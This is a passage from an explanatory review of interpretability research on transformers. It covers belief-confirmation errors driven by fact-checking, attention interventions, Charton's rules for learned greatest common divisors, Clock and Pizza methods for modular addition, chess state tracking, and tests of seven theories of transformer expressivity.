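Nguyen and Salim suspected that the models were answering whether X is true instead of whether the user supposed X. For example, when a user supposed, falsely, that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and then asked whether they supposed it, Gemma 3 12B corrected the history and answered no. Another model sorted 9,000 written answers by their reasoning and classified 43% as mainly checking the facts. On false statements, these answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

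That comparison shows only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim added instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy on false statements, in percent.

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
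| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

One sentence in the prompt removed most of the errors for the ordinary belief verbs. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm beliefs but confuse the task with fact-checking. A failed test therefore does not by itself show that a model lacks an ability.

A weakness of this test is that the right answer is always yes, so a model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score. Changing the order of the options ruled out a preference for the first option, but not for the word "Yes". The instruction against fact-checking also raised accuracy on true statements, from 86.2% to 94.5% for the four belief verbs, so part of the gain could come from a general tendency to agree. Requiring fact-checking gives cleaner evidence, because it lowered accuracy on false statements by 11 points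 but on true ones by only 2, as one would expect if fact-checking causes the errors. Questions whose right answer is no, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", would show whether a tendency to agree explains part of the gain, but Nguyen and Salim leave them to future work.

### What did measuring attention add?

Nguyen and Salim also measured how much attention the models paid to the false statement just before answering. For each question, they took the last token of the prompt, $T$, and added up its attention weights on the tokens of the statement, $S$. They then averaged over all $H$ heads in all $L$ layers:

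$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in S} \alpha^{\ell h}_{Tj} .$$

In all ten models, the average share was higher when the answer was wrong. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, and remained so after correcting for the length of the statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the average share was 2.2% for wrong answers and 1.6% for right ones.

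This pattern is consistent but hard to interpret without the behavioural results. A model has to read the statement both to check it and to confirm that the user believes it, so more attention to the statement doesn't show which of the two the model is doing. The right and wrong answers also belong to different questions, and some false statements may both receive more attention and be corrected more often, for example because the error is obvious.

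Nguyen and Salim therefore lowered the raw scores of the statement's tokens by a constant in every head and layer while the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B they subtracted 2, which shrinks these tokens' weights relative to all the others by a factor of about 7. Accuracy on false statements rose from 59% to 71%. As a control, they asked the same model whether the statements were true. On this question, the intervention lowered accuracy on false statements only from 83% to 80%, so it had not simply made the model say yes more often.

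In this one model, attention to the statement seems to contribute to the errors. In eight of the others, average accuracy changed by about one point or less, and in Llama 3.2 3B it fell by 2.4 points. The method may be too weak to give a clear negative result, because the statement's content could still reach the answer through the other words in the prompt.

The attention measurement did not predict where the intervention would work, though it was a reasonable lead. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had the largest difference in attention to the statement between right and wrong answers, with an 86% higher share for wrong ones. Suppressing that attention barely changed the model's average accuracy, which went from 64.7% to 64.4%. Telling the model not to check facts raised its accuracy on false statements from 33% to 96%.

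## Can a model be explained from its inputs and outputs alone?

Researchers who know every correct answer to a task and the theory behind it can use a few rules to predict almost everything a model outputs, including its mistakes, without looking inside the model. These rules describe the function the model computes but don't establish its mechanism, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways.

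### Three rules for the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 45 and 60, it is 15. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find this divisor for random pairs of numbers up to a million. The models read and wrote numbers as digits in a chosen base. In base 10, the pair 160 and 120 became the tokens +, 1, 6, 0, +, 1, 2, 0, and the correct output was +, 4, 0. There are a trillion possible pairs, so almost every test pair was new to the model.

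Charton sorted the test pairs by their true divisor $k$ and found that three rules describe the answers:

1. The model gives the same answer, $f(k)$, to almost all pairs (99.9%) with divisor $k$.
2. The divisors it gets right are products of the primes that divide the base.
3. For any other divisor, it answers with the largest number from rule 2 that divides $k$.

If $D$ is the set of divisors the model gets right, then

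$$f(k) = \max\{d \in D : d \text{ divides } k\}.$$

In base 10, whose prime divisors are 2 and 5, $D$ has 13 members up to 100: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. Pairs with divisor 15 get the answer 5, because 5 is the largest member of $D$ that divides 15. Pairs with divisor 7 get the answer 1. The table shows the models' usual answers in two bases.

| True divisor | 7 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 32 | 50 |
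|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in base 10 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 50 |
| Answer in base 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 2 |

The base matters because the last digits of a number reveal some of its divisors. In base 10, a number that ends in 0 or 5 is divisible by 5, and the last two digits determine whether it is divisible by 4. The last digits don't show whether it is divisible by 7. Charton infers that the models check last digits, and states that in practice they learn only the divisors that the last two digits can reveal. That fits bases 210 and 420, but the base-10 model also learned 8 and 16, which require the last three and four digits. The three rules hold either way, since they don't describe how the model tests for divisibility.

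### What the accuracy figure hid

The base-10 model was right on 84.7% of random pairs. But most random pairs have a small common divisor. The probability that it equals $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

which is about 61% for 1, 15% for 2 and less than 0.01% for 100. A model that always answered 1 would therefore be right 61% of the time. In base 997, a prime, the model got only the divisor 1 right and scored 61.3%.

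Adding up $P(k)$ for the 13 divisors in $D$ gives 84.3%, very close to the measured accuracy. (Charton's appendix predicts 88.6%, but its formula for bases with more than one prime factor is wrong.) So the rules explain both the overall score and the individual answers.

Charton also used a second test set in which every divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common. On this set, the base-10 model got only 13 of the 100 divisors right. The base-420 model got only 38, despite its 96.8% accuracy on random pairs. As with BERT's shortcuts in language tests, a high average score on typical examples hid a systematic failure on rarer ones.

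Changing the training data helped much more than changing the model. When Charton showed the base-10 model many more small numbers, it learned 48 divisors instead of 13. Making large divisors more common as well raised the count to 65, and to as many as 91 in larger bases. The models learned small primes that do not divide the base, often suddenly after long periods without progress. The rules mostly still held once these primes were added to rule 2.

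### When the rules break down

When Charton made all divisors equally common in training, the rules partly failed. The base-10 model still sorted pairs into the same classes, but its answer for each class kept changing. At one point in training, it answered 1 for the class of all pairs whose divisor is not a multiple of 2 or 5. After two more rounds of 300,000 examples, it answered 73, then 7, then 13. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single round, although the number of divisors the model got right stayed at 14.

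According to Charton, the model learns to answer with the smallest divisor in each class because that divisor is normally the most common in the training data. When all divisors are equally common, training does not favor the smallest. Rule 3 therefore depends on the training data as well as on what the model can compute.

In base 1000, the model's answers eventually stopped being predictable. After 400 rounds, it gave 18 different answers to pairs with divisor 1, none of them more than 13% of the time. Yet after 740 rounds, it got 95 of the 100 divisors right. It was still worst on the smallest divisors, answering only 43% of pairs with divisor 1 correctly.

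### Errors that follow from the mathematics

An earlier study, *What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022), looked for structure in wrong answers. One task was to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a symmetric 5 × 5 matrix $M$. An eigenvector is a direction in which multiplying by $M$ only stretches or flips a vector, and the eigenvalue is the factor. The model had to output five eigenvalues $\Lambda$ and a matrix $H$ with the eigenvectors as its columns, so that

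$$H^{\top} M H = \text{diag}(\Lambda).$$

The columns of a correct $H$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The model's answers satisfied the equation to within 5% in 92.0% of cases. The eigenvalues it predicted were within 1% of the true ones in 99.9% of cases, so nearly all wrong answers still had correct eigenvalues. For 6 × 6 matrices, accuracy was only 43%, but the eigenvalues were right in 99.6% of cases.

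Most failures occurred because the columns of $H$ were not quite at right angles. The condition number of $H$ measures this. It is the ratio between the most and the least that $H$ stretches any vector, and it equals 1 for a correct $H$. Predicting success when the condition number was below 1.045, and failure otherwise, was right in 99.3% of cases. This rule identified 96.7% of the failures, which is more informative than its overall accuracy because always predicting success would have been right in 92% of cases.

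For matrix inversion, Charton could predict failures without running the model, because nearly all of them involved input matrices with a large condition number. For these matrices, even a close approximation of the inverse can give a product far from the identity when multiplied by the original. Any approximate method would have this problem, so it explains when the model fails but reveals little about how the model works.

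Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied errors that are more specific to what a model has learned. Their task has two loops. The first replaces an odd number $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even, and the second halves that result until it is odd. Starting from 13, the first loop gives 20, and the second gives 10 and then the answer, 5. The models learned to handle short loops first. In base 11, accuracy was only 37%, but when the first loop had one or two steps, the model consistently behaved as if the second had just one, which would give 10 for 13. In over 90% of failures across the models, the calculations were correct but the number of steps was wrong.

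### Knowing the function and knowing the mechanism

Charton and Narayanan write that their observations give "a full account of the algorithms learned by the models". The main objection is that inputs and outputs show which function a model computes, but many algorithms can compute the same function. Charton provides some evidence for this. Recurrent networks without attention learned about as many common divisors as transformers did, with 15 in base 10. If the same rules describe both kinds of network, those rules don't show what attention contributes.

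Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, show what an account of the mechanism looks like. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Every perfect model for this task gives the same answers, so the answers cannot distinguish one method from another. By examining the weights, they found that the model treats addition as rotation, like the hand of a clock moving from 10 to 1 when three hours pass:

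1. The model represents each number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It does this for five values of $k$, which correspond to clocks that run at different speeds.
2. The attention heads and the feed-forward block combine the two numbers using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$.
3. Each possible answer $c$ gets a score of roughly $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, where the $\alpha_k$ are constants. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

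On any one clock, some wrong answers lie right next to the correct one and score almost as high. These wrong answers differ from clock to clock, so adding each answer's scores across all five clocks makes the correct one stand out.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested this explanation by intervening on the model. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the prediction error by 70%. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward block with simple trigonometric formulas, which had no effect on accuracy.

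A reader of attention maps would be unlikely to guess how this calculation uses the attention weights. The weight that one head puts on the first number rises and falls in a regular wave as the two numbers change. The sum always depends equally on both numbers, so a large weight here does not mean that the first number matters more.

Nanda and colleagues also saw progress that accuracy did not show. The model first memorised its training examples and did poorly on new ones. It then built up the rotation method over about 8,000 passes through the data, while its error on new examples hardly changed. That error fell only later, as the model discarded what it had memorised.

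### Two methods with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found models that solve modular addition by another method. Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The "Clock" method, used by the model that Nanda and colleagues studied, adds the angles. The "Pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out the sum from its direction. If the numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. The models compensate by using several circles, each with different pairs opposite each other. An ordinary transformer used the Clock method, and one with constant attention weights used the Pizza method.

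The outputs can reveal the difference if one looks at the scores for all possible answers. For one circle, they are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Under the Pizza method, but not the Clock method, the scores shrink as the two numbers move apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Full output scores can therefore help identify a mechanism, but the researchers first had to know which candidates to compare.

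How different the two methods are depends on the level of description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these networks do not learn fundamentally different solutions, because they all turn two positions on circles into one, though through different intermediate steps. That seems a fair description of what the methods share, but it leaves out that one of them works with constant attention weights, which is the difference that matters for attention. Similarly, the bracket-language models made correct predictions with very different attention maps.

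Finding the mechanism takes much more work, though. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort for a small model with a single task. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) also points out that for most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a proposed circuit may be "merely a plausible-looking artifact". Rules like Charton's may be more useful to someone who only wants to know which inputs a model will get wrong, as long as the new inputs resemble those used to find the rules.

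### Chess as a test of hidden state

In chess, the moves so far determine where every piece stands, so researchers can check more than whether an answer is right. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) trained a model with the design of GPT-2 small on up to 200,000 games. The model's only input was the moves, each written as a starting square and a destination, such as "f1b5".

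This notation lets researchers test the model without training a probe. After the moves "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6", they add "f1", where White has a bishop, and the model predicts a destination. The legal destinations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the model predicts g1, it may not represent the piece as a bishop, which can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may not be tracking the pawn there.

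Toshniwal and colleagues tested a chess model on positions at least 51 moves into a game that did not occur in training. Of the predicted moves, 74.0% were legal after training on 15,000 games and 97.7% after training on 200,000. When they asked about a piece other than the one the player moved next, 91.9% were legal with the largest training set. They also trained a version that sometimes saw the type of piece before a move, so that they could ask where, for example, a knight stands. Its answer was a suitable square at least 99.6% of the time.

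This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model's own predictions reflect the position. It still does not show whether the model keeps something like a board in its hidden states or works out the relevant squares each time. Restricting attention partly answers this question. In the model trained on 50,000 games, limiting attention to the last 50 tokens reduced the share of legal moves from 92.9% to 86.0%. The model therefore benefits from direct access to earlier moves, though information from them can still reach the prediction in several steps through the layers.

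### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Theorists try to prove what transformers can and cannot compute, rather than studying one trained model at a time. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven such theories. Most replace the transformer with a simpler mathematical model and classify a task as easy or hard depending on whether that model can solve it for inputs of any length. One exception is Sensitivity, a theory about what transformers can learn. It predicts that a task will be hard when changing a single bit of the input often changes the answer.

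The researchers applied the theories to 19 tasks, proving new results where a prediction was missing. They then trained small transformers on each task and tested five pretrained language models, which had to answer without written reasoning. A task counted as easy if at least one model scored 90% on the longest inputs, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The table shows how often each theory was right. The last row, calculated from the paper's results, is a baseline that calls every task hard.

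| Theory | Main simplification | Small models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Attention only counts or averages | 16 of 19 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | Each head picks one earlier position | 15 of 19 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Each head picks one position anywhere | 12 of 19 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | Circuits that can add and compare | 10 of 19 | 4 of 17 |
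| MPC | Positions exchange messages and compute freely | 10 of 19 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Only the effect of single bits matters | 6 of 9 | 2 of 7 |
| Baseline | Every task is hard | 11 of 19 | 15 of 17 |

No theory fits all the results, and the baseline outperforms every theory on the pretrained models. Altabaa and colleagues note that predictions of "hard" were much more accurate than predictions of "easy". This is partly because most tasks turned out to be hard.

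The individual errors are more informative than the totals. Theories in which each head attends to only one position predict that a transformer cannot tell whether most bits in a string are 1, but small transformers learned to do this, even on strings eight times longer than those in training. C-RASP predicts that transformers will fail at the task induction heads solve, because attention in C-RASP cannot depend on the content of the tokens, but small transformers learned that task too. A good theory must therefore allow attention to both average over many positions and respond to content, as real attention does.

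A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason, and counting right and wrong predictions would not reveal this. Four theories predicted that transformers would fail at parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. According to three of them, transformers cannot express the solution. But the small models failed even on strings of eight bits, with a training accuracy of at most 59.1% on 65,536 examples. There are only 256 such strings, few enough to memorise, so the problem was apparently that training did not find a solution. The fourth theory, sensitivity, comes closest to this explanation.

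### Do findings on small models carry over to large language models?

Specific findings about small transformers often do not carry over to pretrained models. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers learned to find the majority bit and to look up an item in a list by its number, but none of the five pretrained models could do either on the longest inputs. The pretrained models could tell whether a graph contained a particular link, which the small ones failed to learn. The small models did learn it when the researchers gave them feedback on every link instead of only the final answer, so a task's difficulty can depend on the training method.

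Size alone probably does not explain these differences. Charton trained models ranging from 300,000 to 714 million parameters to find common divisors in base 30, and their accuracy stayed between about 93% and 95%. But all of these models learned a single task from examples made for it, whereas a large language model learns many tasks at once from ordinary text and goes through further training before people use it.

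Large models can also write out intermediate steps, which the seven theories do not cover. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the longest lengths tested. The exceptions were binary addition, bracket matching and one of the list tasks. The answer format probably caused the bracket-matching failures.

Evidence that transformers can use a certain mechanism carries over better. Researchers can then look for that mechanism in larger models, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. But none of the five pretrained models solved the simplest induction task on the longest inputs without reasoning. A model may contain a suitable mechanism and still not use it reliably when a prompt describes the task in words.
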